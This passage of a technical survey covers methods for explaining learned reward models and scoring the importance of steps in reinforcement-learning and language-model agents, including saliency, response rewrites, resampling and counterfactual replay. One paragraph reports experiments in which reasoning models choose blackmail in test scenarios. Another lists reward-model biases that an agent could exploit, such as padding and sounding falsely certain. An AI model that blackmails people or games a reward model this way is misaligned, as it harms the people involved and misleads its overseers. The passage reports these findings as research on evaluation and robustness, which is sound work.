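| Hero | 4,398 ± 2,046 | 1,044 ± 543 |
| Enduro | 915 ± 167 | 628 ± 136 |
| BeamRider | 4,438 ± 797 | 4,681 ± 950 |
| Pong | −19.9 ± 0.7 | −19.9 ± 1.0 |
| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 |
| Ant robot, medium-skill data | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 |

Zhang and Kashima count nine datasets where the weighted model did better. Its average was higher on ten, though by less than 0.5% on one of them, and many of the differences are well within the errors. The Pong result is little help in comparing the models, because both agents lost nearly every point and scored close to the minimum of −21. They suspect that the framework does worse when many states carry some reward, because it assumes that only a few states matter.

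### Small weights with large effects

The preferences constrain only the product of the weight and θ · e(s), while the penalties apply only to the weight. The network can therefore shrink a weight and enlarge the representation e(s) to compensate. If it makes every representation ten times as large and every weight a tenth as large, all the rewards stay the same, but the first penalty falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. This uniform scaling does not change the ranking, but it makes the penalties much less effective at removing states.

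An uneven change can reverse the ranking:

| State | Weight | θ · e(s) | Reward | Preference probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Both states belong to a clip that starts with a probability of 0.88. Y has five times the weight of X, but X has three times the effect on the return. A large weight can also mislead, because a state has no reward if θ · e(s) is zero, and the smoothness penalty can keep its weight high when its neighbours are critical. The reward function may therefore hardly depend on some of the flickering frames, despite their weights.

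The error is possible with these numbers, but they are not evidence that it occurred. When Zhang and Kashima removed high-ranked states from training data, their weights identified useful demonstrations better than the sizes of the rewards did, so the weights do carry information of their own. But that is evidence about what a learner needs, not about what the reward function depends on. An analyst can compare |w(s)| with |R(s)| across many states to see whether the two rankings agree. A developer can also prevent the problem by scaling every e(s) to the same length during training. A state with a very small weight could then have a large reward only if θ were very large.

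### Which parts of the input the reward function reads

Michaud and colleagues use three methods to find which pixels in a state affect the learned reward. The first calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the reward changes as each pixel changes slightly. The second blurs patches of the frame, as Greydanus and colleagues did for policies. The third feeds the reward function hand-made inputs to test a specific idea about how it works.

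One test used a small grid where the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 when it moves onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward function receives the frames before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires both frames because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the earlier frame shows where the goal was.

The gradients were much larger for the second frame. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward function had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if it isn't. They checked this with three edited inputs:

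- With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1 instead of 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1.
- With many goals, the output was negative instead of 1.

Michaud and colleagues trained this reward function directly on the true rewards, which should be easier to learn from than human preferences. Its outputs matched the true reward in ordinary play, but it still computed them by a different rule.

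Yet the wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the grid with goals in both corners. The function gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. A new agent trained on those outputs did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, since reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the rule would matter if the grid had an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

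The Atari results were similar. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball, but in Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the display when it gives the reward, so the function only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates it one step later. Removing the display made the Seaquest outputs much noisier. Agents trained on the learned reward averaged 712 points with the display and 540 without it, compared with 1,746 and 934 for agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was therefore still useful for training without its main input. Zhang and Kashima hid the score display in their Atari experiments, which prevents a learned reward from relying on it.

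A large change in a reward function's output need not change the best policy. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change what the agent should do, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it a great deal. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency methods detect major faults in a reward function but also flag many harmless differences.

### Comparing two courses of action

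*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* changes the agent's behaviour rather than the image. Each explanation pairs part of an original run with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average learned reward for each. The alternative comes from real actions in the environment, so it can't contain an impossible state. The method needs an environment that it can reset to earlier states.

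A search chooses the pairs using six criteria. It favours pairs with a large difference in reward, similar behaviour and a starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions. It also favours alternatives that are short, that earn a high learned reward and that differ from earlier examples. The paper compares a tree search over possible actions with a simpler method that departs from the run for three actions and then follows the policy again. The tree search found better pairs but took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5.5 for the simpler method.

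The test environment was a burning building where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network, used in place of a human reader, was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of unseen ones. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at no more than 0.60, so the examples conveyed part of the reward function but left out a lot. The network learned most from pairs with large differences in reward. The paper tested only one reward function and no human readers, who may learn better than a network from shorter examples.

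Short alternatives also leave the shaping problem unsolved. At the junction on the corridor map, one step to the bridge and one step to the detour both earn 0 in the first two versions of the reward. In the third, the step to the bridge earns 0 and the step to the detour earns −4. If both branches run to the end of the episode, the bridge earns 4 more than the detour in all three versions, because the branches share a starting state and the potentials cancel. Comparing total learned rewards therefore measures the importance of a decision without depending on where the reward function places the reward. This is the rollout method described earlier, with the learned reward in place of the true one, and it takes just as much computation. The totals must cover the whole episode, since averages over branches of different lengths would bring the problem back.

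### Rewriting responses for language reward models

Reward models for language models usually give one score to a whole response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes training them with the same formula, using the response's score in place of the clip's return. Since there are no state rewards to inspect, analysts edit the response and score it again. Deleting words can leave broken text unlike anything in the training data, so most researchers ask another language model to write the edited version.

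The main difficulty is changing only one attribute of a response. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a method by Jiang and colleagues that edits a response along a chosen attribute. Under these instructions, the rewriter must improve only that attribute, but must also make the response better than another that scored higher. These requirements conflict whenever improving the attribute isn't enough to make the response better than the other one.

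In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) account for the side effects of rewriting a text by rewriting it twice. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they didn't start with a vowel, changing nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowered the reward by 2 points.

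As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite, averaged over many reviews, became less accurate, while those from two rewrites stayed near zero. The correction works if the side effects are the same on average in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute under study. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also uses rewrites of rewrites to study reward models' biases.

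For real reward models, comparing the average rewards of long and short responses suggested a strong preference for length. The corrected estimate, which uses two rewrites, was much smaller. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between long and short responses.

These methods test attributes that the analyst has picked in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose its own explanations for why one response scored higher than another, such as "answers the question before giving context". They test each explanation as follows:

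1. A language model looks for the behaviour in both responses and quotes up to five short phrases from each as evidence. It discards the explanation unless the behaviour is clear in the higher-scoring response and missing or much weaker in the other.
2. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It edits around the quoted phrases and leaves everything else alone, including mistakes.
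3. The reward model scores both edited versions. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

Explanations that pass become good examples for further training of the explainer, and an equal number that fail become bad ones.

To check that the edits were small, He and colleagues had two language models grade them on a scale of 1 to 10 for 50 pairs of responses. Additions averaged 9.5 or better and removals 9.2 or better. When the rewriter worked without the quoted evidence, additions scored almost as well, but removals fell to between 8.0 and 8.4. The check is limited because one of the graders, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, and no people graded them.

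Some of the published edits have side effects. In one example, the explanation was that the response asks the user which type of wave they mean. The rewriter added this question to the lower-scoring response by replacing its irrelevant final question, which asked whether there are water waves on the moon, and the reward rose by 2.5. Removing a clarifying remark from the better response lowered its reward by only 0.3, so part of the larger change may come from deleting the irrelevant question. Rewriting twice could help separate the two effects.

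Edits can be stricter when a program can check the answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) probes a learned reward by changing the final letter or number of an answer, or one component of a program or database query, and keeps the edit only if a checker confirms that the result is valid but wrong. It also adds a harmless prefix to some versions as a control. The correct version scored highest in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the task. In the multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks, only the final answer changed, so the result doesn't show whether the reward would detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

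Success rates were much lower for the open-ended explanations. On the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without the special training and 21% for the method by Jiang and colleagues. The best explainers reached 41% and 45% on the other two reward models. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so edits that moved the reward at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

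He and colleagues also grouped the explanations for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, into 15 general preferences. Some were reasonable, such as breaking a solution into steps or pointing out a false premise. Others had little to do with quality, such as a friendly tone or a stated confidence level. From cases where the reward model disagreed with human judges, they identified six habits that an agent could exploit:

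- padding an answer with repetition
- using more formal or technical language
- restating the user's own context
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more certain
- attaching precise-looking uncertainty figures

They then added these habits to responses that people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of such exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained. On a third model, Skywork, the targeted examples added just 0.4 points.

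Srivastava and colleagues build similar edits into training without first identifying the reward model's biases. They have a language model raise or lower one real quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and train the reward model to score the two versions accordingly. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, so that style alone doesn't raise the score. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%.

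## Resampling steps in language model agents

A language model agent's action is a piece of text, such as a sentence of reasoning or a call to a software tool, so replacing it with a random one would produce gibberish. The analyst instead restores the context from before the step, has the same model write the step again, and lets it continue to the end. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the new step may differ from the original, but it is always something the model might have written. This procedure is called resampling, and repeating it many times shows how often the run would have ended differently.

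Resampling draws the replacement from the agent's own policy, so it finds only the steps where the agent's own variation decides the result. It misses choices that the agent always gets right and mistakes that it always makes. In the corridor example, a well-trained agent crosses the bridge safely on every redraw, so the bridge scores 0. The junction also scores 0 for the agent that always takes the detour, although its decision there loses 4.

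### Redrawing a sentence of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the sentences that reasoning models write while working towards an answer. They generated 100 continuations from the point just before each sentence, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place, and 100 from the point just after it. They then compared the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

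importance of S = Σₓ p′(x) ln [p′(x) / p(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of runs that end in answer x when the model keeps sentence S, and p′(x) is the share when it writes something different.

Many redraws only reword the original sentence. To remove these, Bogdan and colleagues used a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept a redraw only if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median across their data.

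The filter can change the score substantially. Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of the runs that keep a sentence, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Half of the redraws reword the sentence and also reach 80%, while the other half take a new approach and reach 40%. All the redraws together reach 60%, which gives a score of 0.10. If the filter drops the rewordings, only the 40% group remains and the score rises to 0.38. The score has no sign, so a high value can mean that the sentence made a correct answer much more likely or much less likely.

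The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. Sentences that set out a plan or managed uncertainty, for example by going back to check an earlier step, scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

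An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, instead ranks calculations as most important. The rankings differ because an earlier plan often determines the calculation, so a model that resamples it usually does the same one again. A low resampling score therefore means only that the model would probably have done the calculation anyway, and the answer may still depend on it.

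One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not detect this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

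The evidence covers only 20 solutions per model, all to problems chosen because the model's results varied. Resampling a calculation yields fewer alternatives that differ in meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about 10 such alternatives remain. They did not formally examine error correction. An error that the model reliably corrects will get a low score because it has little effect on the final answer.

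### Finding the step that caused a failure

For agents that use tools, the usual question is which step made a run fail. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which language models that only read the transcript found the responsible step about 14% of the time at best. His program instead changes a step, runs the agent onward many times and measures how often it still fails. It offers five interventions:

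- redraw the agent's action from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the context before the step
- switch to a different model from that step onward

The first is ordinary resampling. Forcing an action or switching models can also expose a mistake that the original model makes in every redraw.

Suppose a colleague asks an agent to book a meeting room for "next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week. The agent looks up the free rooms, works out the date, makes the booking and writes a confirmation. It misreads the date 40% of the time, and in the recorded run it booked the wrong Friday. The other steps never introduce or correct an error.

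| Step | Failure rate when the agent restarts before it | Effect of resampling | Rise in failure rate from keeping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the rooms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Work out the date | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Make the booking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Looking up the rooms scores as high as misreading the date, although the lookup did no harm. Restarting from the first step also makes the agent work out the date again, and redoing that step rescues the run. Any step before the real mistake gets an inflated score for the same reason.

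Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this the point of commitment, the last step where deciding again could still save the run. In the example, it is the step where the agent works out the date. The program also found the right step in a synthetic three-step test where the middle step determined the outcome.

The step that the rule picks can depend on how many continuations the analyst samples. Suppose the agent notices the wrong date 5% of the time while making the booking. With 20 continuations, the run would succeed about once, which is usually too rare to rule out an effect of zero. With 1,000 continuations, the small effect would be clear, and the rule would pick the booking instead of the date.

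The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing restarts before and after each step, as Bogdan and colleagues do for sentences. This needs no extra runs, because the restart after one step is also the restart before the next. With the 5% chance of noticing the error, the date would score 0.57 and the booking 0.05, however many runs the analyst used. The scores are noisier, though, because each is the difference between two estimates.

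### Splitting the blame between two steps

Scoring steps one at a time is also misleading when a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step process in which the third step was irrelevant. His figures imply that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Both went wrong in the recorded run.

| Steps held as recorded | Chance of failure |
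|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Resampling from the first step redraws both steps and lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling from the second step keeps the first mistake and has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 that the two steps can account for together. The point-of-commitment rule would attribute the failure to the second step alone. Comparing restarts before and after each step gives the right total but splits it unevenly, with 0.21 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, only because of the steps' order.

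A step's Shapley value averages its effect over both orders in which the two steps can be held. Holding the first step raises the failure rate by 0.21 if the second is free to vary and by 0.70 if the second is already held, so its value is 0.455. The second step has the same value by symmetry. Shah's program estimated values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, with a total of 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

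The test confirms that the estimator works when the answer is known, but real agents pose a difficulty that the synthetic process avoids. To calculate a Shapley value, the program must keep some recorded steps while redrawing earlier ones. In the booking example, it might force the agent to book a room that the new search did not return. The agent might never produce such a combination itself.

### Replacing a step with a correction

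*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a proposed correction instead of a fresh draw. A language model sees the failed run and suggests three small edits to the step. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any edit turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Because the edits don't have to be steps the agent would usually take, this method can find mistakes that the agent would repeat in every redraw.

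A score of 1 shows that a repair is possible at that step, but not that the error began there. In the booking example, correcting the date in the booking call would work even though the agent misread the date one step earlier. Trying more proposals can raise a step's score but never lower it, so the step's apparent responsibility depends partly on how many proposals the program tries.

Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks, but in three of them a model predicted what would have happened after the edit. They executed the repaired runs only in the fourth, a set of Python programming tasks, where the repair rate was 41.2%. A simpler method, in which the model revised its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of failures on the same benchmark, though with larger edits.

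### What a fair replay requires

Resampling assumes the analyst can return the agent to exactly the same situation. Even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, models on shared servers can produce different outputs for the same input because the way the server groups requests causes small rounding differences. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

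The tools must also be repeatable. Resampling a booking step 20 times with a real tool could make 20 bookings, and a search engine may return different pages on different days. Shah excludes tools with side effects and uses simulated tools with repeatable results. Software repositories are easier to handle because a program can restore the files and rerun the tests.

Even with a perfect restart, the runs soon stop being comparable step by step. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) took a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removed its chosen action from the list of options, and ran it again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1% of cases. The vocabulary overlap between the pages reached in the two runs was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same vocabulary.

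These figures probably exaggerate the divergence that resampling would cause. Aghzal and colleagues forced the agent to choose a different action, whereas resampling often repeats the original one. They also used live websites, which can change between visits. Still, an analyst can't assume that step 8 of one run corresponds to step 8 of another. Comparing final outcomes remains valid, but random differences in the later steps add noise. Giving both runs the same random draws would reduce that noise, but Shah notes that this is hard once their contexts differ.

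### How many runs it takes

Sampling 20 continuations from each step of a 30-step agent run requires 600 partial runs. If every step takes equally long, these use as much computation as 310 complete runs. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, an average solution needs about 14,400 continuations.

Twenty continuations also give only a rough estimate. If half of them succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs, or 2,400 for the 30-step agent. A Shapley estimate needs far more runs because it averages over many random orders in which the program restores the steps, and each order takes about 600 runs at the original precision.

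Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured how repeatable such scores are, using 172 steps from an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each step he ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. He reran the original action because a run that failed once might succeed on another try.

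The scores from the two experiments had a linear correlation of 0.736, but the rank correlation was only 0.330. One likely reason is that a few effects were large in both experiments, while chance changed the order of the many small ones. Only three of the 172 effects had error bounds that excluded zero. Rankings within a single run agreed better, with a median rank correlation of 0.600, although Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs because of ties. A similar budget may be enough to find a few steps with large effects, but not to rank all the steps reliably.

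Two other methods reduce the number of replays. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) predicts the effect of every action and replays only a random selection. If the probability of a replay is q, the corrected score of a replayed action is

prediction + (measured effect − prediction) / q

Actions without a replay keep their predicted score. The average score is correct even if the predictions are poor, but individual scores can be far off. With a prediction of 0.2 and q = 0.1, a measured effect of 1 gives a corrected score of 8.2. The correction is therefore better suited to training, which averages over many actions, than to explaining a single run.

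*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trains a model on past replay results to predict which events in a new run would have large effects. The model's top five choices had a recall of 0.93 on types of run absent from its training data, so they could give an analyst a shortlist for replay. The replays used to determine the correct answers did not cover random continuations, so the result may not carry over to agents whose outcomes vary from run to run.

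### Training on the steps that matter

Developers often train language model agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It runs the same task several times and gives every step in a run the same credit, based on how that run's reward compares with the average across the runs. Developers can use importance scores to give more credit to the steps that affected the result.

*CARL* first measured importance directly in agents that answer questions by searching the web. It redrew the action at 294 states from 70 tasks, then had the agent always choose its most likely words, which removes deliberate randomness from the rest of the run. It defined a state's importance as the standard deviation of the final reward across these redraws. Redrawing the action had almost no effect at more than half of the states, but at about 10% the standard deviation exceeded 0.4. If the reward is either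 0 or 1, the agent succeeded in between 20% and 80% of the redraws at those states. States where the agent chose a search or a page to open mattered more than those where it summarised or answered.

Measuring every state this way during training would take too long, so *CARL* uses the entropy of the agent's action as a proxy. It estimates entropy by sampling several actions and averaging how improbable they are under the model, adjusted for length. The effect size implies that a state of high measured importance has higher entropy than one of low importance about 71% of the time. The proxy is likely to make some errors, because entropy may be high when a search can be worded in many ways, even if every wording finds the same page.

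During training, *CARL* branches the run mainly at high-entropy states and updates the model only on actions from states where it tried more than one action. The table compares F1 scores averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| *CARL* | 58.4 |
| *CARL*, branching at random states | 56.2 |
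| *CARL*, updating on all actions | 57.5 |

With longer runs of up to 32 actions, the lead over GRPO grew to 1.8 points while the number of actions used for updates fell by 72%. The comparison with random branching is the most informative because it indicates that entropy helps choose where to train. But no version chose states by their measured importance, so the gain does not show how much accuracy is lost by using entropy as a proxy.

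*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) found that uncertainty can be a poor guide to which steps benefit from help. The researchers gave agents one of four kinds of help at every step except the last, and ran about 82,000 continuations to see where it improved the result. Within a failed run, the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the gains from advice based on past failures. The experiment did not test where resampling an action changes the outcome, and unlike *CARL*, none of the measures sampled several actions.

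Zhang's experiment supports the same conclusion. In 30 failed runs, he went back to the step where the agent had been least confident and switched to the alternative that had worked best in earlier replays. The success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the agent repeated its original action, but only 3.3 points higher (interval −2.1 to 13.3) than when he made the same kind of switch at a randomly chosen step. Most of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a better action rather than the right step.

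Chen and colleagues measure importance by resampling before training starts. They restore a context, sample several actions from the agent's policy, and run several continuations from each action. The context's importance is the variance between the actions' average rewards. Karino and colleagues used the same measure, but with actions drawn uniformly at random.

Suppose two steps each have four equally likely actions. At the first step, the actions lead to success with probabilities 0, 0, 1 and 1, and at the second with probabilities 0, ½, ½ and 1. The agent succeeds half the time from either step, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.25 at both. The choice of action accounts for all of this variance at the first step but only half of it, 0.125, at the second.

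A small sample can create a difference between actions where none exists. If every action succeeds half the time and the analyst runs four continuations of each, chance alone gives their averages a variance of about 0.06. Chen and colleagues subtract the part they expect from chance. Their corrected scores correctly identified the better step to train in the two tasks described earlier:

| Task | Step trained | Corrected score | Change in accuracy (points) |
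|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | After the tool arrives | 0.0267 | +14.3 |
| Missing tool | Before the tool arrives | 0.0103 | −4.5 |
| Missing detail | Before the user supplies it | 0.0361 | +3.8 |
| Missing detail | After the user supplies it | 0.0000 | +1.0 |

This tests an importance score more directly than *CARL* does, because the measured ranking determined which step was chosen. But the test covers only two choices between two steps, and guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The size of the score also did not predict the size of the gain, as the highest score went with a gain of only 3.8 points. The reward mattered as well as the step, since accuracy in the missing-detail task barely moved when Chen and colleagues kept a single reward for the whole run and changed only which steps they trained.

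In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) resample steps while training agents that fix software bugs. They choose up to four steps per run, favouring those where the agent is uncertain or is editing files. At each step, they restore the repository, sample a different action and let the agent finish. The credit for the original action is the original run's final reward minus the alternative run's, so it is always −1, 0 or 1.

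On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, their agent solved 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for GRPO after the same training time on the same hardware. The gain depends on replay taking little computation. In a shorter experiment with a fixed amount of computation, the method solved 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%. When saving, restoring and replaying took four times as much computation, the method solved 33.2% and its advantage disappeared.

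Another comparison tested whether the benefit came only from finding better runs. A version that trained on the alternative run whenever it beat the original solved 34.4% of tasks. A version that used the difference in reward as credit solved 36.2% with the same budget. The differences therefore contain useful information on average, but a single difference is weak evidence about its step. If two actions each succeed half the time, their results will differ in half of comparisons. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise warn that their checks do not prove that individual steps caused the result.

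Concentrating credit on a few steps can also make training worse. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service agent in a simulated shop and varied only how they distributed the same credit across a run. Spreading it evenly raised the agent's score on new tasks from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating it on the steps that made visible progress lowered the score to 0.510, about the same as concentrating it on random steps (0.513).

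Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. The agent needed a chain of five to eight tool calls to succeed, but in 98% of runs all the visible progress came at one step, when it changed the shop's database. The earlier lookups received no credit, although the agent could not have made the change without them. The experiment does not directly test the methods above, because it did not use a resampling score to measure progress. But resampling would also give a low score to a lookup that the agent makes correctly every time, even if the rest of the task depends on it.

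## Perturbed inputs unlike anything the agent was trained on

A perturbation score measures importance only if the output changed because the perturbation removed something the agent needed. The output can also change a lot because the perturbed input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the agent's training data. Training shapes a network's outputs only for inputs similar to that data. On other inputs the network has to extrapolate, and its output may not be sensible.

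Let f be the trained network, s the original input and s′ the perturbed one. Let g be a network of the same design whose training included inputs like s′. The change in output has two parts:

f(s) − f(s′) = [f(s) − g(s′)] + [g(s′) − f(s′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the missing information and the second is the effect of extrapolation. An ordinary perturbation score gives only the total. The direction of the error depends on what the perturbation produces:

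| Perturbed input | Scores affected | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| An observation no episode could contain, such as a frame with a black patch | Saliency maps, state scores summed from them, effects of edited text | Often too high for images, too low for text |
| Features that cannot occur together | Scores that change or hide one feature at a time | Either direction, sometimes with the wrong sign |
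| A real state the agent never visits | Losses from rollouts after random actions, Q-values read in that state | Too high as a measure of the decision's stakes |
| Behaviour missing from a reward model's preference data | Any score based on the learned reward | Either direction |

### Frames and texts that no run would contain

A blurred or black patch can look like an object. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes agents that sometimes confused the blurred patch with the target they had to find. Blurring an empty corner can then change the agent's output a lot, so the saliency map marks the corner as important. Frames with a lot of empty background would get inflated saliency totals. The paper's remedy was to average frames from many episodes and fill each patch from the average image.

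Perturbing text can produce the opposite error. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which reasoning models may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or copied them from another model or another run, so the sentences were foreign to the context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point and picked new sentences with the intended meaning.

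The foreign sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it. About a quarter of the foreign sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. An analyst who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that doubt hardly matters to the decision to blackmail.

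### Features that cannot occur together

Suppose a car drives along a 100-metre track, and its network receives both the distance travelled, d, and the distance remaining, r. The two always add up to 100, so the three formulas below give the same output in every possible run, and training cannot favour one over another. Which one the network learns depends on its design and its random starting values.

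The table shows each feature's Shapley value when the car has travelled 40 metres, assuming r and d both average 50. The middle columns replace a hidden feature with its average, and the last column replaces it with the value implied by the other feature.

| Network's formula | Credit to r, average fill | Credit to d, average fill | Credit to each, implied fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 0 | 5 |
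| 100 − d | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5r + 4d − 400 | 50 | −40 | 5 |

The average fill creates impossible inputs, such as a car that has travelled 40 metres and has 50 left. In the bottom row it gives credits of 50 and −40, although the output is only 10 above average. The implied fill avoids impossible inputs, but it gives the same result for all three networks, so it can't show which distance a network uses.

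*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that extrapolation errors affect every non-trivial variable importance method that shuffles features without restriction. It proposes shuffling in ways that preserve the links between features. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that a sound importance score needs at least one additional model.

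Perturbing a categorical feature can also produce an impossible input. If three on-off inputs encode a traffic light, changing one can make the light red and green at once. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) treats such inputs as a single feature and replaces the whole category with another valid one.

### Real states the agent never visits

Replacing actions in a simulator produces only possible states, but the agent may have no experience of them. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured the effect on simulated walking robots. They took states from the middle of one agent's successful runs and handed control to another agent trained for the same task. The original agents rarely failed from these states, so success was possible.

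On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed 3.9% of the time when they started from states they had reached themselves, and 81.6% of the time when they started from states other PPO agents had reached. For SAC, another training method, the rates were 0.9% and 38.0%. On a four-legged robot, which balances more easily, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time from other agents' states. Even humanoid agents trained to withstand altered observations failed 77.0% of the time when they took over from others trained the same way.

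A rollout that reaches such a state can produce a large loss even if the random action barely harmed the robot's prospects. The loss is real, but it combines how much the original decision mattered with the agent's inability to recover. Grushin and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, where an agent lost a second point after its random actions had ended. These failure rates don't estimate the error in a typical rollout, because a few random actions would usually move a robot less far from its normal behavior than a change of agent does.

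Using the fall in Q-value as a proxy for lost return can exaggerate the loss further. When the SAC agents successfully took over from other SAC agents on the humanoid, they earned an average return of 2,733, almost the same as the 2,743 of the agents they replaced. But their networks' average Q-value was 305 in those states, compared with 590 in their own states.

### Behaviour missing from the preference data

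Human preferences constrain a learned reward only for behaviour like that in the clips people compared. Suppose those clips all came from skilled agents that crossed the bridge on the corridor map safely. The reward model would have no training data on the fatal exit, whose true reward is 0, so its score there could be wrong.

With the true reward, the worst action on the bridge loses 10 and the worst action at the junction loses 4. If the reward model predicts 8 for the fatal exit, the loss on the bridge appears to be 2 and the junction ranks first. If it predicts −20, the loss on the bridge appears to be 30. Running real actions in the simulator rules out impossible states but does not prevent these errors.

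Deleting a state from a clip does not create unfamiliar inputs if the reward model scores each state separately, because the remaining inputs stay the same. Deleting words from a response that the model scores as a whole can produce an input unlike its training data.

### The argument for retraining

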